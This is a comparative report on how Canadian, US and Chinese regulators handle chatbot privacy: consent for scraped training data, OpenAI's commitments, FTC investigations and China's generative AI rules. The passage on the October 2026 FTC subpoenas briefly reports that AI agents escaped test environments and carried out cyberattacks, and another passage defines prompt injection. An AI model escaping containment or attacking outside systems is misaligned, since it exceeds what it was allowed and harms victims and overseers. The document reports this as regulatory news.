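| Regulator | When scraped data may go into training | Outcome | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal) | With implied consent, if the risk is low enough and people can expect the use | Conditionally resolved | Recommendations only |
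| British Columbia | If the person voluntarily gave the data for that purpose and the purpose was obvious, or received a notice and did not decline | Unresolved | Can issue orders |
| Alberta | If the person voluntarily gave the data for that purpose and it was reasonable to do so, or received a notice and did not object | Unresolved | Can issue orders |
| Quebec | If the person was clearly informed when the data was first collected, or consented to a third party passing it on | Unresolved on consent and retention; conditionally resolved on purpose, individual rights and accountability | Can issue orders |

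The federal commissioner agreed that OpenAI had lacked consent in 2022, but decided that the company may rely on implied consent from now on. He reasoned that the filter and the models' training to refuse private questions have reduced the risk, and that people now know roughly how companies build chatbots. In support, he cited a 2025 Supreme Court decision that laws should not be read as "frozen in time".

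The second reason works for a post that someone publishes today, but it is weak for a blog entry from 2009, whose author could not have expected anything of the kind, and weaker still for what a friend wrote about Anna. The commissioner conceded that such material will remain in future training data and accepted the small amount left.

British Columbia and Alberta could not take this route, because their laws specify when silence counts as consent. Anna did not give OpenAI her diagnosis for training or any other purpose, and she received no notice that she could decline. Better filtering and greater public awareness would not change that. The two regulators concluded that OpenAI's models are built on scraped data for which it has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent under their laws. Taken literally, this conclusion would make almost any large language model unlawful in both provinces.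 But the regulators declined to rule on models they had not examined, and they issued no order.

Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, considered what people knew when they first published their information. It accepted that a well-informed adult who posts publicly may have to expect others to use the post, but it wanted OpenAI to check that this applied. OpenAI had argued that it could presume that anyone who posts about another person has permission. The Commission told OpenAI to exclude such data when in doubt. For children under 14, a parent must generally consent. OpenAI also invoked an exception for journalistic material. The Commission accepted this for some licensed news but not for the web at large, because predicting likely words involves no editorial judgment.

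Quebec differs most from the others on users' chats. Since September 2023, it has required technology services with privacy settings to start at the most private one. ChatGPT's default allowed training on chats. OpenAI argued that the rule is about sharing data with outsiders, and that in any case users click "continue" when they sign up. The Commission replied that the rule also covers collection and use, and that clicking "continue" is a choice to use ChatGPT, not to weaken its settings. It recommended that OpenAI leave training off until a user turns it on. Hardly anyone in Canada had opted out, so changing the default would probably protect far more people than any notice.

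### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI rejected the findings but agreed to a list of measures with deadlines counted from publication.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | Publish a blog post for Canadians on its privacy practices, the limits of ChatGPT's accuracy and the categories of training data, and promote it in the Canadian media |
| 6 August 2026 | Explain its sources of training data in plainer language; warn people without an account, before their first prompt, that it may use chats for training |
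| 6 November 2026 | Make data exports readable and explain how to challenge them; confirm to the regulators that archived datasets stay out of model development; test a safeguard that refuses to give the names or birth dates of public figures' minor relatives |
| Every quarter until all are met | Report to the regulators with evidence |

All the commitments with deadlines had come due by December 2026. OpenAI sends the quarterly reports to the regulators but did not commit to publishing them. Outsiders can check the blog post and the warning shown before the first prompt, but not the controls on the archive.

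OpenAI's commitments are much milder than the regulators' first recommendations. The regulators had wanted OpenAI to stop collecting data from sources rich in personal information, such as social media and forums, and to use personal information to train future models only with valid consent. They had also asked it to "untrain" existing models or demonstrate why it could not. The commitments include none of these measures. OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without untraining them, and says it did not build its current models on them. None of the four regulators fined the company.

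### A settlement or a fiction?

Philippe Dufresne, the federal privacy commissioner, defended the result in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), saying that OpenAI's measures will significantly limit the personal information in new models. He cannot issue orders, so without an agreement he would probably have faced years in court. His office's dispute with Facebook, over an investigation that ended in 2019, reached the Supreme Court only in March 2026.

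In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, Teresa Scassa (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, sees value in such a negotiated solution but objects to its legal basis, implied consent. She writes that implied consent is often a convenient fiction and here "moves closer to fantasy". In her view, the commissioner used it in place of the legitimate interests basis in European law. She blames Canadian law more than the commissioner.

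Her point can support opposite complaints. People who take consent seriously will find the federal remedy too weak, since OpenAI may go on using data about people who never agreed. The consent standard in British Columbia and Alberta will seem unworkable to those who want Canada to have chatbots, because no scraper can meet it. OpenAI made this second complaint, arguing that the laws may not suit technologies whose makers have no direct relationship with the people in their data. The regulators replied that changing the law is up to legislatures. In the Facebook case, the Federal Court of Appeal had also held that a company cannot reduce its duties by choosing a business model that makes them impossible to fulfil.

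A legitimate-interests rule would be more honest than implied consent, because a company would have to argue openly that its need outweighs people's rights. Canada came close to adopting a version of this rule in Bill C-27, a failed federal reform. Scassa considers the bill's version inferior to the European one. It was an exception to consent that still depended on what people expect, so it would also have been an awkward fit for scraping. When the findings appeared, the government had not introduced a replacement, and according to Scassa, British Columbia and Alberta were waiting for the federal government to act before they reformed their own laws.

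Dufresne also called for modern privacy laws, while insisting that the existing ones apply to AI. Quebec's example shows that modernising a law does not necessarily make it less demanding for providers. Of the four laws, only Quebec's has been reformed recently, and the reform introduced the rule on default settings, which OpenAI fought hardest. Scassa notes that one can read this as better protection or as an unnecessary barrier.

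### Threats of violence and the police

The joint inquiry dealt with information that OpenAI discloses too freely, but in early 2026 Canadians were also arguing about its decision not to report a user to the police. On 10 February an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. It had considered telling the police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

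Federal ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national standard on when AI companies must report. The company promised to refer more cases and to set up a direct contact with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

Privacy law did not prevent OpenAI from disclosing information. PIPEDA lets a company do so without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, provided that it then tells the person concerned in writing without delay. A company may also go to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is about to break the law. The act permits these disclosures, whereas a reporting duty would require them. The difficulty is deciding what should trigger that duty.

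Canada's Supreme Court faced this problem in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), when it allowed a psychiatrist to reveal what a defendant had told him, although solicitor-client privilege covered the conversation. The court considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the danger was of death or serious injury, and whether it was imminent. OpenAI's threshold was similar, and the Tumbler Ridge case did not meet its imminence requirement, since almost eight months passed between the ban and the attack.

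A lower threshold would catch more such cases, along with many harmless ones. ChatGPT had several million monthly users in Canada in January 2024. If one in 10,000 of five million users wrote something violent in a given month, that would be 500 accounts. Most of these users would presumably be writing fiction, venting anger or describing their own despair, and police would have little information to tell which ones were dangerous. People in distress, including some who confide in nobody else, might also stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew it could lead to a police visit.

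A duty to report threats is also in tension with the remedies in the privacy case, because a company would have to scan private conversations to find threats and keep enough information to identify the writer. A narrow duty would limit the harm to privacy. It would require a trained person to review the chat before anyone calls the police, and it would require the company to share only what the police need and keep a record that a privacy regulator can inspect. Such a duty could drop the requirement that a threat be imminent when a user names a target and describes a plan, without requiring a report on everyone who writes about violence.

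## The US Federal Trade Commission's questions to OpenAI

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so no federal agency could ask, as the Canadian regulators did, whether OpenAI had people's consent to train on their data. In July 2023 the FTC instead questioned OpenAI under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a much broader rule that has forbidden "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce since 1938. Its questions covered most of what European and Canadian authorities were investigating. The agency has published no findings since.

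### Deceptive or unfair

A company deceives consumers if something it says, omits or does is likely to mislead people acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a possible example. Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. When users ask whether their chats are private, the chatbot calls itself "a safe, confidential space" and promises not to share anything without permission. The company's privacy policy suggests that it can sell at least some chat histories. If the company sold them without asking, the FTC could call the promise deceptive, even though no employee wrote it, because deception does not require intent. The company might answer that reasonable people would not rely on a fictional character to describe its privacy policy.

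A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. Suppose a provider stores chats in a database without a password, as DeepSeek did, and a thief uses them to blackmail users. The users could not have avoided this because they could not inspect the database, and leaving out a password benefits nobody. The practice would be unfair even if the provider had never promised to keep the chats safe.

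Neither test gives people the rights they have under the GDPR. A provider needs no legal basis for scraping, and Anna Keller cannot demand a copy of her data or its deletion. Companies also have a reason to write vague privacy policies, because they are then less likely to break a promise.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It could fine Facebook $5 billion in 2019, a
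 case The Regulatory Review cites as a precedent, because Facebook had broken an earlier order. More often, the agency obtains an order about future conduct. Flo Health's period-tracking app reportedly passed sensitive data to Facebook and Google, and the FTC made the company notify its users and tell the recipients to destroy the data. The photo app Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos, and in 2021 the FTC made it delete the models it had built with those photos. No authority in Italy or Canada has ordered OpenAI to do anything as drastic as deleting its models.

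### The demand of July 2023

A civil investigative demand is a kind of subpoena that the FTC sends before it decides whether to sue. The recipient must answer written questions and hand over documents, and the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Such a demand is not an accusation, and the agency normally keeps it secret. The demand to OpenAI became public when The Washington Post published a redacted copy on 13 July 2023, just over three months after campaigners asked the FTC to investigate.

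The law firm Foley & Lardner counted 49 questions and 17 categories of documents in the FTC's 20-page request to OpenAI. According to another firm, Alston & Bird, the FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices relating to privacy and data security, or to the risk of harm to consumers, including harm to their reputations. The agency also said it would consider whether to seek money from the company.

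ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* reports that the FTC asked whether OpenAI had scraped or bought its training data, how it had vetted the data, and what it did to remove personal information. The FTC also asked how OpenAI checked the outside companies that connected their products to ChatGPT, and whether anyone had used "prompt injection", which is input written to make a model ignore its instructions. Frankfurt Kurnit, which specialises in advertising law, was struck by how much the FTC asked about marketing. The agency requested OpenAI's public statements about the accuracy and limits of its products, and any research on what consumers understood about them.

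Several of the questions correspond to duties that companies in Europe, Canada or Korea already had by law.

| What the FTC asked OpenAI | Comparable duty elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Where the training data came from, and how OpenAI removed personal information from it | Tell people the source of their data and collect no more than necessary (GDPR) |
| What complaints it had received about false or harmful statements about people, and how it handled them | Keep personal data accurate and correct errors (GDPR; Canada's PIPEDA, to the extent the purpose requires) |
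| How many users the March leak affected, what it exposed, and how OpenAI responded | Report a leak within 72 hours (GDPR) or, in 2023, 24 hours (Korea) |
| How users could opt out or have data deleted, and when OpenAI refused | Respect objections and erase data on certain grounds (GDPR) |
| What risks it had identified, and how it assessed them | Assess high-risk uses of personal data before starting them (GDPR, Article 35) |

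Of the FTC's questions, those about the leak come closest to the reporting duty in Article 33 of the GDPR, which requires a company to report what kind of breach it was, roughly how many people it affected, the likely consequences and the company's response. The FTC asked for much of the same information, but almost four months after the leak. Section 5 of the FTC Act does not require a company to report a leak to the agency on its own initiative.

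To challenge scraping, the FTC would have needed a broader reading of the law. The law firm ArentFox Schiff thinks the agency might have argued that people who post on a social network share information for one purpose, and that it is unfair to use it for another, such as training a language model. This would have brought American law close to the GDPR's purpose limitation. The firm expected "serious implications" for training if the FTC adopted the argument, but the agency has brought no public case against OpenAI that tests it.

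False statements about people are also hard to fit into Section 5. The Regulatory Review notes that FTC cases about reputational harm are rare. The Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer could not have avoided the injury, since people can't stop others from asking ChatGPT about them. But the FTC's 1980 policy statement says that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The agency would have a stronger case if someone had lost a job because ChatGPT invented a criminal conviction.

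Sam Altman said he was disappointed that the demand had leaked but that OpenAI would work with the FTC. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023) quotes him as saying that OpenAI designs its systems "to learn about the world, not private individuals". The FTC can use a public statement like this as evidence in a deception case. It can also use the voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI and six other companies made at the White House later that month, which included testing models for misuse and publicly reporting their limitations. Alston & Bird suggests that the FTC could treat a departure from these commitments as unfair or deceptive, so Section 5 can make a voluntary promise binding on the companies that make it.

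### The dispute over the FTC's authority

Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, argued that existing consumer-protection law applied to AI. When she testified before the House Judiciary Committee on the day the demand leaked, the Republican congressman Dan Bishop objected that libel is normally a matter for state law. Khan answered that libel was not the agency's focus, but that misusing private information in training could be a form of fraud or deception.

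Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected at greater length in a letter to Khan dated 11 September 2023 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2023), which he acknowledged ChatGPT had helped to draft. He accepted that the FTC may act against unfair or deceptive practices, but argued that Congress had never authorised it to regulate the data and code behind AI systems. He asked eight questions, including what evidence the FTC had against OpenAI before it sent the demand.

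That question assumes a stricter standard than the FTC Act, which requires only a reason to believe that the recipient may have information relevant to a violation. Cruz describes the Act's standard in roughly these terms earlier in the letter. OpenAI clearly had relevant information, since it had announced in March that it had exposed subscribers' payment details.

Cruz also argued that the FTC should look at the harm people do with a product and leave its design alone. He compared the demand to regulating the design of mobile phones to enforce the do-not-call registry, a list of people whom telemarketers may not call. The comparison has some force when a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam emails, but not for the March leak, which happened because of how OpenAI had built its service. The FTC has brought scores of cases over weak data security, and ArentFox Schiff calls the data security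 part of the demand "tried and true territory".

Cruz's objection about speech is much stronger. The FTC asked about complaints concerning the "safety challenges" that OpenAI had listed for GPT-4, which included disinformation and "harms of representation", such as demeaning stereotypes. Cruz replied that Congress has not forbidden such speech and may not have the constitutional power to. A company that has to account to a regulator for what its chatbot says about politics may well make the chatbot's answers more cautious, although a defender of the FTC can say that it only asked for records.

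He also complained that OpenAI would have to "snitch" on users who wrote prompts to get around its filters. The FTC had a legitimate reason to ask about these prompts, because the same technique can extract personal data from a model, but it could have learned how the attacks worked without identifying the users.

By 2026 Republicans ran the FTC, and it gave people who worried about government influence over speech a new reason to object. On 1 July it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about alleged political bias in chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). Later that month, Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalled the agency's 1978 attempt to limit television advertisements for sugary food in children's programmes. The Washington Post mocked the FTC as a "national nanny", and Congress cut back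 its powers.

### What came of the investigation

The FTC has not sued OpenAI over the matters in the 2023 demand, announced a settlement or said that it closed the investigation. Many of its investigations end without action, so its silence does not show whether it found a violation. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review investigations begun under President Biden so that they would not "unduly burden AI innovation". The OpenAI investigation began under Biden, but no result of any review of it is public.

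The agency did finish cases against smaller providers. DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work matched a human lawyer's, agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. That year the FTC also charged Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews with little input from the user, with giving people the means to deceive others. The two Republican commissioners dissented, and in December 2025 the agency, by then under Republican control, set the Rytr order aside. The DoNotPay case was about the company's claims for its own product, while the Rytr case was about what customers might do with the tool, a difference close to Cruz's distinction. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". The three firms paid $930,000 in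 total.

ChatGPT users have also sent complaints to the FTC. In a set published by FedScoop (2025), one person accuses OpenAI of keeping data indefinitely while claiming to delete it, and another objects to the shared links that exposed private chats. These allegations are unproven. For part of 2025, a court had also ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as evidence in The New York Times's copyright suit. But Section 5 covers broken promises to delete data, so the FTC could investigate such a claim without any new theory about AI.

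### Companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025, after a 3–0 vote, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as friends or confidants, especially for children and teenagers. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), Instagram, Instagram's owner Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC issued them under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to provide information for a study without a specific law-enforcement purpose. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of these products, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025).

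The companies had 45 days to answer under oath. The questions in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* are far more specific about business and children than those of 2023:

- monthly revenue and profit for each companion product, with revenue broken down by users' age group
- how many minutes users spend per chat, per day and per month, including the heaviest users
- the 100 most popular characters in each age group
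- how the company decided whether to allow sexual conversations with minors, and how common they are
- which safety measures it considered before and after release, and why it rejected any of them
- what it tells users and parents about risks and personal data

The measures that companies rejected could be the most revealing. If a company knew that a reminder to take a break reduced harm but dropped it because users chatted less, the FTC would have written evidence of both the risk and the motive. The agency can open a case if the answers suggest a violation, though a 6(b) study is not itself a prosecution. The orders also covered compliance with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, one of the few federal privacy laws that clearly apply to chatbots. The act requires a service for children to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under 13, and the FTC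 can seek fines for a first violation.

The FTC does not appear to have published a report on the answers by early December 2026, almost 15 months after it sent the orders. Its earlier study of partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies took just under a year, from the orders on 24 January 2024 (FTC, 2024) to the staff report on 17 January 2025 (FTC, 2025).

Some recipients changed their products in the meantime. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The FTC's order may have contributed, but the company was also facing lawsuits and pressure from parents and lawmakers. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September, but it had announced them before the FTC issued its orders.

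Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why the questions about personal data mattered. The company filed in October 2026 and proposed to auction its users' data. It had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the service, according to Smalley. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C., asked the court to protect the chats. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office wanted a privacy ombudsman to advise the judge, who can restrict or block the sale.

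### New subpoenas in October 2026

The FTC opened another investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It covers OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and other companies. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that it also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

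On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, over twice as long as the 2023 demand. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, and planned to make executives testify. The legal question is still whether the companies treated consumers unfairly or deceptively. That test fits a company that advertised safeguards it did not apply, but it fits less well when a model breaks into another firm's computers during a test run, because the victims may never have been the company's customers or relied on anything it said.

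The week before, a federal task force co-chaired by the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had announced that AI companies must immediately notify the government of such incidents and fix the problem. Section 5 does not require such notice, so the FTC would need another legal basis to punish a company merely for failing to report an incident.

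## China's rules for generative AI services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services include a rule that lets regulators ask any provider where its training data came from, a question the FTC had to send OpenAI a subpoena to ask. Seven government bodies issued the measures in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. The lead agency was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, which also controls what people may publish online. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes the measures as the first legally binding instrument in the world aimed specifically at generative AI.

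China has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022. In November 2022, the CAC and two ministries signed rules on "deep synthesis", meaning media that AI generates or alters. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The rules technically covered text generators too, but Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that regulators quickly decided they needed new ones. They published a draft on 11 April 2023, took comments for a month, and had a final text by July.

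### Who has to comply

Article 2 covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A bank's chatbot is therefore exempt if only its analysts use it, but probably covered if the bank puts it on its website for anyone to use. "Provider" also includes a company that sells access to its model through a programming interface, so according to Inside Privacy (2023), the model's developer and a company that builds an app on it could both be covered.

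Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies block foreign services that break Chinese law. OpenAI itself did not accept registrations from China, but logins were on sale on the shopping site Taobao soon after ChatGPT launched.

### What changed between April and July

*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) is a translation of the April draft. The final text in the table comes from AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

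| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of training data | Be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
| Accuracy of answers | Answers must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
| Illegal content | Filter it, and within three months retrain the model or otherwise stop it from recurring (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model, and report to the authorities; no deadline for the correction (Art. 14) |
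| Identity checks | Require users' real identity (Art. 9) | Omitted |
| Profiling | Do not profile users from their inputs and usage (Art. 11) | Omitted, but do not collect unnecessary personal information (Art. 11) |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch (Art. 6) | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Details of training data | Provide what could affect users' trust or choices, as the authorities require (Art. 17) | Explain the data to inspectors (Art. 19) |
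| Fines where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases (Art. 20) | None; warnings, corrections and suspension remain (Art. 21) |

The accuracy duties changed because companies said they could not meet them. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) reports that industry representatives and lawyers doubted whether anyone could guarantee the truth of training data from the open internet or from other models. A later paper by Sun and Zeng, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, compares the draft with the final text and describes the change as a move from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. Every false answer about a person would have been a violation under the draft, but a regulator now has to ask what the provider did to prevent it, a test close to the GDPR's "every reasonable step".

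The three-month deadline for retraining was dropped for similar reasons. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* cites the cost to companies and says consultation with the industry probably led to the softer wording. Article 14 still names retraining as one way to correct a model.

Deleting the article on identity checks spared providers a duplicate duty but did not give users anonymity. The deep-synthesis rules still require a provider to verify users by mobile number, identity card or a similar method before they can use the service, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) warns that the Cybersecurity Law may also require identity checks.

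Politics also played a part in the softening. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final text, including the ministries for science and industry and the economic planning commission, whose job is to promote AI. Seven Chinese scholars had asked for security assessments to be limited to services that can actually influence public opinion, and the final text does this. Zou and Zhang also quote the legal scholar Wang Liming's view that China's greatest danger was falling behind technologically. A new Article 3 gives development and security equal emphasis.

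One duty became stricter. The draft did not require providers to report illegal content to the authorities, and the final text does.

### The duties, and the statutes beneath them

The Interim Measures rank below laws passed by the national legislature and rely on them throughout. Article 1 lists the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) among the laws they are based on. Article 9 makes a provider a "personal information handler", the PIPL's counterpart to the GDPR's controller, with all the obligations of that role. Article 21 refers to the same statutes for most penalties. The removal of the draft's small fines therefore matters less, because the PIPL allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual turnover for serious violations.

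**Training data.** Article 7 requires providers to use data and underlying models from lawful sources. To use personal information, they need the person's consent or another legal ground. The PIPL resembles the GDPR in many ways but lacks the legitimate-interests basis that OpenAI relied on in Europe. The nearest substitute lets companies make reasonable use of information that people have published themselves or that is otherwise lawfully public, unless those people refuse. Whether training a chatbot counts as reasonable use is debatable.

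Suppose a friend of Anna Keller's mentions her multiple sclerosis on a Chinese forum, and a provider scrapes the page. Anna has not published her diagnosis, and the friend's post probably did not make it lawfully public. The PIPL also treats health information as sensitive and requires separate consent when consent is the basis for processing it. The regulators of British Columbia and Alberta described much the same obstacle, yet China has over a thousand approved services whose makers presumably faced it too.

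**Users' chats.** Under Article 11, providers must keep inputs and usage records confidential. They must not collect unnecessary personal information, unlawfully keep records that could identify a user, or unlawfully pass them on. The Measures set no storage period, so how long providers may lawfully keep these records depends on other laws. The PIPL sets a general limit of the shortest time necessary for the purpose. However, Article 14 requires a provider that catches a user doing something illegal to keep the records and report to the authorities.

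**Access, correction and deletion.** Article 11 also requires providers to deal promptly with requests to see, copy, correct, add to or delete personal information, but it sets no deadline in days. If deletion is technically difficult, as it can be for data inside a trained model, the PIPL requires the company to stop all processing except storage and security measures. The GDPR has no such rule. Read strictly, the PIPL rule would stop a provider from running a model that had memorised Anna's diagnosis. A regulator would more likely accept a filter that blocks answers about her, though the law does not state that a filter is enough.

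**False and illegal answers.** Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of online content. Chinese law previously distinguished content producers from technical services. Producers are directly liable for what they publish, while technical services are liable only if they knew or should have known of a violation. A chatbot provider now has both sets of duties. Zou and Zhang cite critics who find this too heavy a burden, but they themselves defend it, arguing that a provider's training and tuning directly affect what a model writes, even though the user supplies the prompt.

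This is an advantage for people like the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer. Article 4 forbids infringing others' reputation, Article 15 requires providers to offer an easy way to complain, and Article 18 lets users complain to the authorities. If the invented murder counts as illegal content, Article 14 also obliges the provider to report it, which Article 33 of the GDPR does not. But the Measures don't define illegal content, so a provider could argue that a model's unintended error does not count. Zou and Zhang criticise the lack of any route of appeal for users whom a provider suspends after wrongly deciding that they generated illegal content.

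### Political censorship

Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. The April draft also banned anything that might upset the economic or social order.

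These rules impose political censorship, which is hard to reconcile with the duty of accuracy in the same article. A chatbot that truthfully described how the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 would almost certainly break the content rules. Chinese regulators would probably not object if it denied the killings, even though that would be inaccurate.

Technical standards turn these general phrases into tests. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an October 2023 draft would have limited objectionable material to less than 4% of each training dataset and required acceptable answers to over 90% of sensitive prompts, on subjects such as ideology, politics, race and gender. It also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. The standards committee issued a final version in February 2024.

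### Filing, and who learns from it

Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. Chambers describes a second filing, with the CAC's provincial office, for the generative AI service itself. Most of China's filing systems, which cover everything from building projects to the colour of cars, simply create a record. This one became much closer to a licence in 2023, because regulators accepted a filing only once they were satisfied that the model was safe enough.

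By early September 2023, eleven companies had reportedly received approval. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports 64 registered services in December 2023 and 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 for the end of 2025. The latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 services by 31 October 2026. Another 955 apps and functions that call an already filed model had completed a simpler registration with local offices. Foreign companies can also complete the filing. In November 2026, Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) linked to news that Apple's AI service had done so for tablets and laptops.

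The rules give the public little information and the CAC far more. An app must show which model it uses and the model's filing number, and the CAC publishes lists of approved services. The public can also read a short, nontechnical description of each algorithm in the algorithm registry. Screenshots in the CAC's user manual for the registry show that it asks companies to list their training datasets, say whether the data includes biometric or identity information, and upload a report on their own security assessment. The CAC keeps this information private to protect trade secrets. Article 19 also requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, who must keep what they learn confidential.

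The draft had described the details of training data as information that could influence users' trust or choices. Under the final text, only inspectors are sure to get this information. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that Chinese rules of this kind give citizens meaningful protection from companies but none from the party-state. One of the earliest calls for an algorithm registry, however, was about informing the public. In 2016 a student died after trying a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The legal academic Liu Deliang then argued that without a registry, neither regulators nor the public could tell whether Baidu had manipulated its results for money.

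A defender of the system can reply that regulators elsewhere have lacked this information or received it late. In China, a provider has to describe its data before it gets approval. Canadian regulators were never able to examine OpenAI's systems, and Italian regulators learned how OpenAI had chosen its training data only after ChatGPT had been available in Italy for months.

The information Chinese officials receive may be less of an advantage if they cannot use it. At one meeting with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) understood so little about algorithms that the company's staff resorted to metaphors.

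That meeting took place when the registry was new, and the officials have since handled more than a thousand filings. The more lasting weakness is that nobody outside the government can check what officials do with the information. A regulator that tests models for both privacy and political obedience may care much more about political obedience.

### Labels since September 2025

Article 12 requires providers to label generated images, video and other content under the deep-synthesis rules. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, sets out the details. The European Union's AI Act also has labelling duties, but the Chinese rules extend beyond providers to the platforms where people post the content.

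Providers must add a visible or audible label where content could confuse the public. *China released new measures for labelling AI generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) lists "smart dialogue", which includes chatbots, among the services covered. Chatbot providers can put the label in the text or next to it on the screen. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with their name or code and a reference number for the content.

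Suppose someone uses AI to generate a fake video of a flood and posts it on a social network. The platform must check the video's metadata for a hidden label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that AI generated the video. If the label is missing but the person who posted the video declares that it is AI-generated, the notice says that it may be. If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform detects traces of AI, it must mark the video as suspected AI-generated content. This third step is needed because metadata is easy to lose, for instance when someone films a screen, but it depends on detection software, which can miss AI-generated videos and flag real ones.

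If a user asks for a copy without a visible label, the provider may supply it after explaining the user's own duty to label, and must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Combined with identity checks, those logs could help the police trace satirists as well as fraudsters who make fake videos. Labels also do not correct false answers, such as a false accusation of murder.

### Four hours to report, above a million people

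China's newest reporting deadline comes from general cybersecurity rules that took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to anyone who operates a network in China. DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025) explains that an incident can result from a software defect as well as an attack, so a bug like the one behind the ChatGPT leak could qualify.

Operators have four hours to report an incident that is at least "relatively large", such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information, according to Morgan Lewis' *China issues new cybersecurity incident reporting framework* (2025). They must file a fuller report later. The limit is one hour for operators of critical infrastructure, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025). Two higher levels of severity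 begin at leaks affecting 10 million and 100 million people. These rules do not require operators to report incidents below the "relatively large" level.

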